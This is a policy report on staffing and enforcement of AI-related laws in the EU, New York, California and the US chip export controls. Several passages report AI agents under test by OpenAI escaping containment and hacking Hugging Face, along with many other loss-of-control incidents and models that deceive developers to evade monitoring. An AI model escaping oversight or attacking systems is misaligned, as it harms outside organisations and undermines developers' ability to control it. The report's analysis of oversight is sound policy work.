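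The law firm CMS gives a far higher number in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. Its count includes every body that already enforces EU rules on products, from toys to lifts, because any of these products might contain AI. Greece's recycling agency is one of these bodies. Another 208 bodies protect fundamental rights and can demand documents about high-risk systems. Most of the 2,000 will probably see few AI cases, so the shorter list is a better guide to who needs AI specialists.

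Even the shorter list implies a lot of hiring. If each of the 41 market surveillance authorities needed three AI specialists, the total would be 123, more than three times the size of the AI Office's safety team. The AI Act lets these authorities demand the source code of a high-risk system in some circumstances, but CMS doubts that most of them could interpret it. Dividing the work among existing regulators has advantages, because a medicines agency, for example, already has inspectors, legal powers and knowledge of its industry, and would have to learn only the AI part.

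The Act requires governments to give these authorities adequate money, staff and technical resources. It doesn't set an amount, and a government can add AI to an existing regulator's duties without increasing its budget. The number of designated authorities is therefore a poor guide to how many have dedicated funds.

Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the Act, told a conference in May 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" (Riley, 2025, *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise*). He doubted that they would put AI regulation ahead of public services, and pointed out that some already struggled to fund their data protection agencies. Even governments that could afford enforcement might be reluctant to make it a priority, he said, because they are investing heavily in AI companies "and you don't want to enforce against that." Zenner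 was making a prediction rather than reporting budget figures, but the slow appointments since then fit it.

Zenner expected authorities to need at least two to three years to build their capacity. Counting from May 2025, they would be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028 at the earliest, close to the new start dates for the rules on high-risk systems. The postponement therefore gives regulators as well as companies time to prepare. It doesn't give regulators more time to prepare for the Act's bans, most of which have applied since February 2025. A new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images followed on 2 December 2026. In a country that has still not appointed an authority, it is unclear who would investigate a complaint about a breach of these bans.

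### New York, California and Washington

New York announced the first full-time employee of its RAISE Act office on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the act takes effect. He is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). As deputy director, he will oversee the law's rollout. The office will handle registrations and incident reports, receive developers' quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk, and publish a yearly report on the safety of frontier models.

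The office can draw on more than its one full-time hire, since the Department of Financial Services already has staff who handle cyber incident reports. The developers' fees also give the office funding that can grow with its work, which an agency that relies on a yearly appropriation lacks.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate AI unit on 17 November 2026. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act under Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office's economic justice division, according to Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*. The unit will also help enforce laws on chatbots' responses to suicidal users, chatbot features that could harm children, and intimate images made with AI, and it must give technical help to the office's other investigators. These other laws are likely to produce many more complaints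 than the RAISE Act, because the people harmed usually know it. A developer that skips a step in its safety framework may harm nobody for years, so the unit could easily spend little time on frontier models unless its managers reserve staff for them.

California's SB 53 sets up no comparable office and charges developers no comparable fee. The attorney general's existing staff handle cases under the law, drawing on the same lawyers as the rest of the state Department of Justice's work. The department's subpoena to OpenAI in September 2026 shows that it can find staff for a prominent incident. Checking every large developer's framework each year, whether or not anything has gone wrong, would require staff to be assigned more regularly.

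A survey published in November 2026 by the association of state chief information officers suggests that shortages of money and staff are common in state governments. Fox-Sowell reports that 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge. The survey is only indirect evidence about enforcement, because these officials mainly direct the state's own use of AI and do not investigate companies.

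The Great American AI Act, a bill released only as a discussion draft by its sponsors, would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal body that tests AI models. The money would pay for expertise, but the center is not an enforcement agency and cannot fine a developer.

### Pay, skills and computing power

The UK's AI Security Institute studies and tests advanced models, but it can't penalise their developers and relies largely on their cooperation to test models before release. It started with £100 million, more than twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures from the think tank Center for Future Generations cited by Transformer. These are starting sums, not yearly budgets, and the two bodies do different work, so the comparison shows only that Britain initially spent more on building expertise.

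The institute also had more freedom from civil-service procedures, which its chair, Ian Hogarth, compared to working in a startup. At least two AI Office staff moved there in 2025. That is a small loss for an office of 145, but a larger one if both came from a technical team of fewer than 40.

Regulators also lose people to the companies they regulate. Zenner said that technology companies could pay "exponentially more" than national authorities, and that the Commission faced the same competition for talent. He argued that officials need "some real experts" to understand what companies tell them. In the earlier formula, a shortage of experts mainly lowers n, the chance that an examiner notices a violation. An agency can send dozens of document requests and still miss a weak risk assessment because nobody on its staff has carried out a good one.

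Evaluating a frontier model takes several skills. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, evaluators need security specialists to design realistic tasks and engineers to give the model suitable tools and instructions, since a model may fail a task only because the test was badly set up. They also need people who can read the results critically, because a model that refuses to attack a system in a test may do it when a user words the request differently. The test environment also has to be secure. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from one of OpenAI's test environments, which suggests that a regulator with far fewer engineers would find containment difficult too.

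Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the AI safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That expertise suits the incidents of 2026 but would help less with biological risks, where an evaluator has to judge whether a model's answers would be useful to someone trying to make a pathogen. Touzet warned against neglecting biological risks, or the risk of losing control of a model, just because no visible incident has yet drawn attention to them.

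An agency's computing power affects how independent its tests can be. The AI Office can require a developer to give it access through an API, the interface that lets outside software use a model. The model then runs on the developer's computers, which saves the Office money. But the developer may be able to see what the Office is testing, and the Office has to trust that it has been given the same version the public uses. If the Office ran its own copy, it would avoid some of these problems, but it would need suitable hardware and tight security to protect a model that may have cost billions to develop.

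The Office can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts held its first meeting in the summer of 2026. It can advise national authorities as well as the Office, which gives a small country access to specialists it could not afford to hire. But panel members are advisers, not full-time investigators, and they must be independent of AI providers. No more than a fifth can come from outside Europe, although much of the world's experience with frontier models is in the United States. Christoph describes qualified independent evaluators as even scarcer than the Office's own staff.

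An outside expert who leaves after one evaluation also takes away much of what they learned about the company. The contract jobs planned for 2027 could create a similar problem if they are temporary, because an investigation and the court case that follows may continue after the staff who started them have left.

### How many staff for each company

Dividing an agency's staff by the number of companies it supervises gives a rough comparison. For the EU, the table uses two groups of companies. The smaller group is the eight large developers that Soares names in connection with the AI Office's code of practice: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and X. The larger group is the more than 30 providers of general-purpose models to which the Office sent information requests, according to the news site Forkast. That number is uncertain because Forkast dates the requests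 to 29 August 2026, five days later than Mätzler does.

| Staff | Date | Companies | Staff per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, safety team: 38 | July 2026 | 8 large developers | 4.8 |
| AI Office, safety and compliance teams: 72 | July 2026 | More than 30 providers | Less than 2.4 |
| The same teams with all 38 proposed posts: 110 | 2027, if funded | More than 30 providers | Less than 3.7 |
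| Pour Demain's recommended minimum: 160 | 2030 | More than 30 providers | Less than 5.3 |
| New York's RAISE Act office: 1 full-time hire | September 2026 | 8 large developers (assumed) | 0.1 |

The staff figures include managers and people who write guidance, so fewer people are available for investigations. The New York figure leaves out the attorney general's unit and any help from the rest of the department. Some of the eight developers may not meet the law's thresholds, and the list omits Chinese developers. National authorities have no row because they supervise everyone who sells or uses certain AI systems, a group far too large and poorly counted for a useful ratio.

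The ratios also weight all companies equally, although a provider of one small model needs much less supervision than OpenAI. Touzet concluded that because the Office has so few people, it should concentrate them on the small number of providers with the most capable models. On this view, 38 people could be enough, because the largest risks come from perhaps half a dozen companies.

A hypothetical example gives a sense of whether that is realistic. Suppose the safety team can spend half its time reviewing new models, the equivalent of 19 full-time reviewers. If each review takes six people three months, the team can complete about 12 a year. If eight developers each release three major models a year, the team could review only half of the 24 releases. It could review every release from the four most advanced developers if it ignored the others. With 160 staff and the same assumptions, the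 Office could review about 53 models a year, more than twice as many as the eight developers release.

This supports Touzet's position as long as the team only has to review models. But if a formal investigation occupies ten of the 19 reviewers, the other nine can complete only six reviews a year, which halves the Office's routine supervision. Two such investigations would need more reviewers than the team has. The companies under investigation can also afford large legal teams and can prolong a case. An office with little spare staff therefore has a reason to prefer compliance dialogues even when a formal case would be justified.

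The Commission's experience with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, offers some support for concentrating on a few large companies. The Act's duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that platforms nevertheless took their duties more seriously after seeing the Commission ask for information and publish preliminary findings. But he notes that the team behind those cases was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition law.

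Focusing staff on the largest developers leaves the other providers with little supervision, although all providers have to publish a summary of their training data and keep a copyright policy. Checking these documents takes less technical skill than testing a model for dangerous abilities, so the compliance team could do much of it while the safety team deals with the largest developers. It would be harder to respond if a smaller company's next model turned out to be as capable as the leading ones. The Office would need to notice early enough to reassign staff, and because it has fewer than five safety staff for each large developer, it would have to take them from a company it already considered high-risk.

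## Finding violations: hiring algorithms and smuggled chips

An agency with few staff can still enforce a law if violations are easy to see. Violations of New York City's Local Law 144 and of the US export controls on AI chips are both hard to see. The city's consumer agency mostly waits for complaints, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sends officers abroad to check that buyers are who they claim to be and that the chips are where they should be.

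### What the hiring law requires

Local Law 144 applies to software that uses machine learning or statistics to assess people who have applied for a job or promotion, whether it screens out applications early or makes the final choice. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says the law doesn't cover searching a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people have not applied yet.

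The yearly bias audit compares how the tool treats men and women, different racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. Suppose a tool passes 50% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The auditor divides the second rate by the first, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.7. As a rule of thumb, federal regulators may investigate discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8. The city's law sets no minimum and doesn't require an employer to do anything about a bad result. The employer has to post a summary of the audit and notify applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool.

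Employers have a lot of freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. For the law to apply, the software must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. According to DLA Piper, the city's rules limit this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached without it, such as a recruiter's opinion.

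Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. An employer that interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores would need an audit. One that shows recruiters the score beside the CV and tells them to give both equal weight probably wouldn't need one. An outsider can't see whether the second employer's recruiters follow that instruction or pick the applicants with the highest scores.

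### A search of 391 employers

A few months after enforcement began, researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute tried to measure how many employers were complying. For *Null Compliance* (2024), they trained 155 students to search for audits and notices as a job seeker would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask for corrections.

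They found audits from 18 of the 391 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The sample was not typical of the city's employers. The researchers started with 568 organisations that had hired recent Cornell graduates, mostly for professional jobs. They added the country's top 100 internship providers and the employers from a pilot search, which had found audits from 14 employers. They then removed organisations too far from the city and drew 391 at random from the remaining 511.

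Including the pilot employers probably raised the share of employers with audits. If all 14 were among the 511, a random draw would include about 11 of them on average. The other 380 or so employers would then have posted about seven audits, or around 2%, compared with 5% in the full sample.

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so neither percentage is a compliance rate. If a tenth of the employers used covered tools, 18 audits would mean nearly half complied. If half used them, the compliance rate would be about 9%. When an outsider can't tell whether the law applies, a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, a problem the researchers called "null compliance."

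They gave seven possible reasons for finding nothing. An employer might not use such a tool, have never heard of the law, or have decided its tool was outside the definition. It might still be looking for an auditor. It might have kept a completed audit private, sent its notices by email, or posted its documents somewhere hard to find. The last was a real possibility, since students often gave up searching after clicking through an average of 19 pages.

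Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. They may have been right, and employers that were breaking the law had good reason not to reply. Two others supplied audits the students had missed. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City because of the law.

Other evidence suggests that some employers hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. These auditors have an interest in stricter enforcement, and they didn't say how many clients did this. But their account is plausible, because a poor ratio on a public website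 could help a rejected applicant or a federal regulator build a discrimination case, and employers could easily see the city's fine as the smaller risk.

### What the state auditors found

The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit covered the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Among 32 companies, the state auditors found many more potential problems than the city agency had. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells bias audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency took these companies from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had published such audits, so they were not a random sample.

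The city's review therefore covered only employers that had tried to comply, so the earlier 1-in-17 chance of noticing a violation applies only to them. For employers that posted nothing, the chance of being noticed depended almost entirely on complaints.

Complaints are a poor way to find this kind of violation. The agency asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but applicants normally learn that an employer uses one from the notice the law requires. An employer that sends no notice therefore also withholds the information applicants would need to report it. Even applicants who suspect that software rejected them can't see how much weight the employer gave to its score.

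The complaint system also worked badly for people who tried to use it. City operators misrouted most of the auditors' test calls and told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt. Staff did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, and the agency's files often lacked details of a complaint's subject or outcome.

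The auditors searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that might be using or selling hiring tools. The agency didn't routinely do this, and it didn't track when each employer's yearly audit was due. DLA Piper reports that staff also didn't use the agency's own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office about possible violations.

These failures were partly due to a shortage of resources. In June 2025 Mayuga, the agency's commissioner, told a city council committee that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for it when the law passed. She described its approach as "education-first". But keeping a list of audit dates or asking another city department for help costs little, so a lack of money can't fully explain the failures.

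The agency's powers are less clear. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving it no power to investigate or demand documents on its own initiative, but the state auditors concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement. Both could be partly right, because staff need no special power to read an employer's website or follow up a federal case, but they may need one to obtain records that an employer refuses to provide.

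### The city's promises and the question of de facto legalization

The agency told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of their 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, a system for tracking each case, and closer checks of posted audits with help from the technology office. It also promised to monitor whether employers renew their audits every year and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools.

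The agency refused to research why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. It also declined to fully investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found, though it did not rule out reviewing some. These refusals matter more than most of the promises because better complaint handling helps only applicants who already suspect a violation, and most have no way to suspect one.

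It is unclear how much of this the agency carried out in 2026. An August legal briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the December audit as the main recent development under the law. Lawyers can easily miss unannounced investigations, so the briefing is weak evidence that nothing changed. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. The study may give the city better information about how common the tools are, but it involves no inspections.

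In Local Law 144's first two years, an employer that used a covered tool and posted nothing faced so little risk of a penalty that breaking the law was close to legal in practice. The auditors' accounts suggest that some employers knew the law covered them and decided not to publish their audits. It is harder to show that weak city enforcement was the reason. If they feared a federal discrimination suit, they might have kept the audits private even with a more active city agency.

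The Cornell search can't settle this, because it took place only four months after enforcement began, before employers could have learned how little the city was checking. Repeating the search would be more informative. If many of the 18 employers with audits in 2023 still use the same tools but have let their audits lapse, that would be good evidence that they stopped taking the duty seriously. Other employers claim to be outside the law, and where they are right, better enforcement would change nothing because the law's definition doesn't cover them.

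### How chips reach China

The United States requires a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designs most of these chips and usually sells them to server makers, which sell the finished servers on, sometimes through several distributors and resellers. A Chinese buyer without a licence can have a company in a third country order the servers and ship them on. Each resale gives investigators another company to trace, often outside US jurisdiction.

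A front company can take days to set up and years to uncover, according to Grunewald and Fist (2025) in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security. They also argue that American sellers have little reason to look closely at their customers. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully, so knowing less about its customers can reduce its legal risk. The bureau can impose civil penalties on sellers that didn't know about a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to. Employers in New York have a similar incentive not to audit a tool they suspect is biased.

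Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They extrapolated from known cases rather than a direct count. For each of two smuggling routes, they used press investigations to set ranges for quantities such as the number of sellers and how many chips each one sold in a year. They then combined the two routes, weighting each by how likely it seemed.

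They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips or servers containing them. Among sellers who stated their stock, those selling servers had about 1,200 chips on average, and those selling individual cards had about 400. Taken at face value, the listings implied a total of around 100,000 chips. The true total could be higher or lower, because some listings were probably fake or for counterfeit goods, and the largest deals would not appear on a public website.

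The estimate depends heavily on what journalists happen to uncover. In October 2023 the same researchers saw a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, assuming a concerted effort. Their later median was 11 times as high, mainly because newspapers had since reported much larger deals. Many of those reports relied on smugglers and resellers, who may exaggerate their sales. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a study from another Washington think tank, nonetheless concludes that evasion is probably more common than suspected, because smugglers combine several methods whose effects add up.

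The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the computing power that China acquired in 2024 for training AI models, with a range from 1% to 40%. Even 1% would be a serious enforcement failure if a few buyers received most of the chips.

The 2024 estimate is a poor guide to the amount of smuggling in 2026, because the rules have changed. The bureau used to presume it would refuse licences for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, but since 15 January 2026 it has considered applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. A Chinese company that can buy an H200 legally has less reason to smuggle one, though it may still want newer chips it can't get a licence for.

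### Six officers for most of Asia

In June 2025 the bureau had six export control officers to cover East, South and Southeast Asia. One of them handled inspections, investigations and contact with companies across Southeast Asia and Australasia. Much of the suspected smuggling passed through that region. Chinese law and a US-China agreement also limit what the bureau can investigate inside China, so it needs to catch most shipments before they get there.

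Servers for AI work typically contain eight chips, so 140,000 smuggled chips would fill 17,500 servers. If six officers had to find and check them all in a year, each would need to inspect roughly 12 servers every working day. They would also have to check lawful shipments, since they can't know in advance which shipments are illegal.

Servers arrive in large batches, so an officer can check thousands of chips in one visit to a data centre. But a visit only shows where the chips are that day. In one case described by Grunewald and Fist, a broker had about 2,400 chips placed in a Malaysian data centre in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect. The chips went to China some weeks later, and an inspection before then would have found them in place.

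Funding also limits enforcement. The bureau spent $55 million on export enforcement in 2024, and that money covered many goods besides AI chips. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the profits from just three reported smuggling cases that year exceeded this sum, and that chip smugglers could spend over 15 times as much on their operations as the bureau could on enforcing the chip controls. Both comparisons rely on guesses about smugglers' profits, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if those guesses were considerably wrong.

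The bureau's total budget was $191 million in June 2025, when the White House was asking for $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year. A Senate bill for 2027 would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Cuts have been planned too, and Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes protests against them from both parties. Extra money would take time to help, because an officer posted abroad needs to know the local companies and, ideally, the language. In May 2024 the bureau reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on its own staff.

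### The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

Prosecutors have brought more chip-smuggling cases than one might expect from these staffing numbers. Between the start of President Trump's second term in January 2025 and mid-November 2026, they charged 17 people in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). Singapore also arrested three people in early 2025 who were accused of misstating the final destination of servers worth $390 million.

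US prosecutors charged six men in chip-smuggling cases within three weeks, according to an April 2026 opinion article in CyberScoop. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants in one case had set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. In a case announced on 25 March, they accused two Americans and a Chinese national of planning to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is more than $280,000 per chip, so the 600 items were probably servers.

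The value of these cases suggests that the government finds more than a tiny share of smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist value more than 100,000 smuggled chips at several billion dollars, and prosecutors allege smuggling on a similar scale, though over more than one year. If a few large networks handle most of the trade, a small number of investigations could uncover much of it. But prosecutors often bring charges after the chips have reached China, when the United States has little chance of getting them back.

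The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, shows how long this can take. The Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but the joint statement of November 2026 still referred only to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

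The two departments published that statement to defend their handling of the case. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The timeline supports some of the criticism, since at least five months passed between the start of the investigation and the on-site check. It doesn't show how many chips moved in that time, or whether investigators were gathering evidence that an earlier visit would have put at risk.

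The affair also put pressure on Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. By the end of the month he had returned and Nvidia had announced larger export-control and national security programmes (Dille 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). A seller that checks its own distributors could do more than a few extra government officers, because it already has the sales records.

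The joint statement also says that financial penalties in export cases have risen eighteen-fold compared with the previous administration. That figure covers all export controls, including the Applied Materials settlement over chip-making machines. Such machines are easier to police than chips, which are small and made by the million. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* points out that manufacturers make few of the machines, which are heavy and difficult to move, install and maintain. A large penalty for exporting machines is therefore weak evidence that the bureau can find missing chips.

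### Why the two agencies need different repairs

New York City relies on complaints from rejected applicants, who have a reason to complain but rarely have the information to recognize a violation. Hiring more people to answer complaints would help little unless the city also asked employers which tools they use and how. It could start by demanding the same short set of documents from a few hundred large employers, if the law gives it that power.

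The chip controls have the opposite problem. A server in the wrong country is plain evidence of a violation, but there are far more servers than inspectors can visit, and neither the buyer nor the seller wants to report the deal. More officers would help, especially in Southeast Asia, but even ten times as many would have trouble tracking chips that are moved after an inspection. Grunewald and Fist therefore also want exporters to notify the bureau whenever restricted chips change hands. They propose software that would let owners prove their chips are not in China, so that officers could concentrate on chips whose owners haven't provided that proof.

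Confusion over the rules makes violations even harder to detect. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide licensing requirements from the previous administration. Quartz (2026) reported that this may have let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy advanced chips without licences. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained in guidance that sales to such subsidiaries had needed a licence all along. An inspector who found those chips in Malaysia in early 2026 would have found them where the paperwork said they were, and might not have recognised a violation.

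### Renting chips from a distance

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time in a data centre in another country and training a model there over the internet. An officer who counts the servers won't detect this, because none will be missing.

The United States extended its controls to this practice on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that share work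 over a network count as one.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer belongs to a qualifying American company. This should help the officers in Southeast Asia, because the bureau can examine buyers before the chips are shipped. But it also gives the bureau more applications to process.

Policing remote access will take different skills from checking shipments. Investigators will need customer contracts and usage records, and will have to trace who owns customers that may be registered in third countries. They must also show that the exporter knew how the data centre would use the chips, which again gives sellers a reason not to ask. Foreign companies will hold much of this evidence, and it will be as hard for outsiders to see as a New York recruiter's use of a score.

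The Bureau of Industry and Security has to enforce a rule it did not write. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen this happen before. If the drafters didn't ask the bureau's investigators what evidence they could realistically obtain, the bureau may struggle to prove violations. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Their applications will give the bureau its first list of places to check, but operators that don't apply will be harder to find.

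## Laws that start late or do not reach the conduct

An agency that knows what a company did can do little about it if the law doesn't cover the conduct. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. OpenAI announced the incident itself, so California didn't need inspectors to discover it. But the state concluded that SB 53, its new law on frontier models, had not required OpenAI to report the break-in.

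### Why SB 53 did not cover the break-in

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of incident.

| Incident that a developer must report | How the break-in compares |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No reported theft of weights and no reported injuries |
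| A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm | Nowhere near the threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

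The deception category excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. That exclusion might not have applied, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty. The state would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than escaped while nobody was watching, and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely. The state decided that the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

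Legislators had foreseen this type of event. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control, but they set the threshold for harm very high. A reporting rule is most useful for near misses, since officials would learn about a disaster that killed 50 people even without a report.

In response to opponents, legislators limited some categories of incident in the bill to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and let developers keep their assessments of risks from internal use out of public view.

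Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the mistake was Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of Wiener's earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047. That bill might well have covered the break-in, because it would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request.

Even a duty to report would not have made the break-in itself a violation. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement about its risks, failing to report an incident, or departing from its own safety framework. No clause prohibits testing a dangerous model in an insecure environment. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in 2025 that the law doesn't require a developer that finds a catastrophic risk to mitigate it. The developer must follow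 the mitigation plan in its framework, but it decides what the plan contains.

The law has particularly few rules for models that are still being tested. A developer must publish a risk summary when it deploys a model, but giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. The framework has to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Large developers must also send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. But the law doesn't define internal use, so it's unclear whether an experiment on an unfinished model counts.

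Closing these gaps will probably take another statute. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but its task does not include the definition of an incident. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say in *Trust but Verify* that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. After the break-in, OpenAI also asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

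### California sues under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept the tests under strict control. It also alleges that, over several weeks, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

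The state accuses OpenAI of concealing how often this happened. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The gap matters more if the undisclosed incidents were serious, but the state says OpenAI refused to provide details and answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

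OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Anthropic's models also gained access to outside organisations during tests, which supports the claim that the problem is widespread but isn't evidence against the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

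The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The civil penalties Xinhua lists also come from the Unfair Competition Law, so the state doesn't appear to be bringing a separate SB 53 claim. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, which lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

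Bonta might have been able to bring an SB 53 claim. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and making misleading statements, and SB 53 penalises similar conduct. But the state would have had to show that the policies were part of OpenAI's safety framework, or that the statements concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. SB 53 also excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law has fewer such limits. Legislators wrote it broadly to cover new and creative kinds of misconduct, according to the *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*.

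The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, whereas Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. To get an order under the nuisance law, the state must show interference with rights that a community or a substantial number of people share. OpenAI will probably argue that attacks on a few organisations don't meet that test.

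As with New York City's hiring law, the total penalty under the Unfair Competition Law depends far more on how violations are counted than on the amount for each one. That amount is small, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half of what SB 53 allows for a single violation. But California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person a business misled. If a judge found a million misled customers, one defendant could owe up to $2.5 billion.

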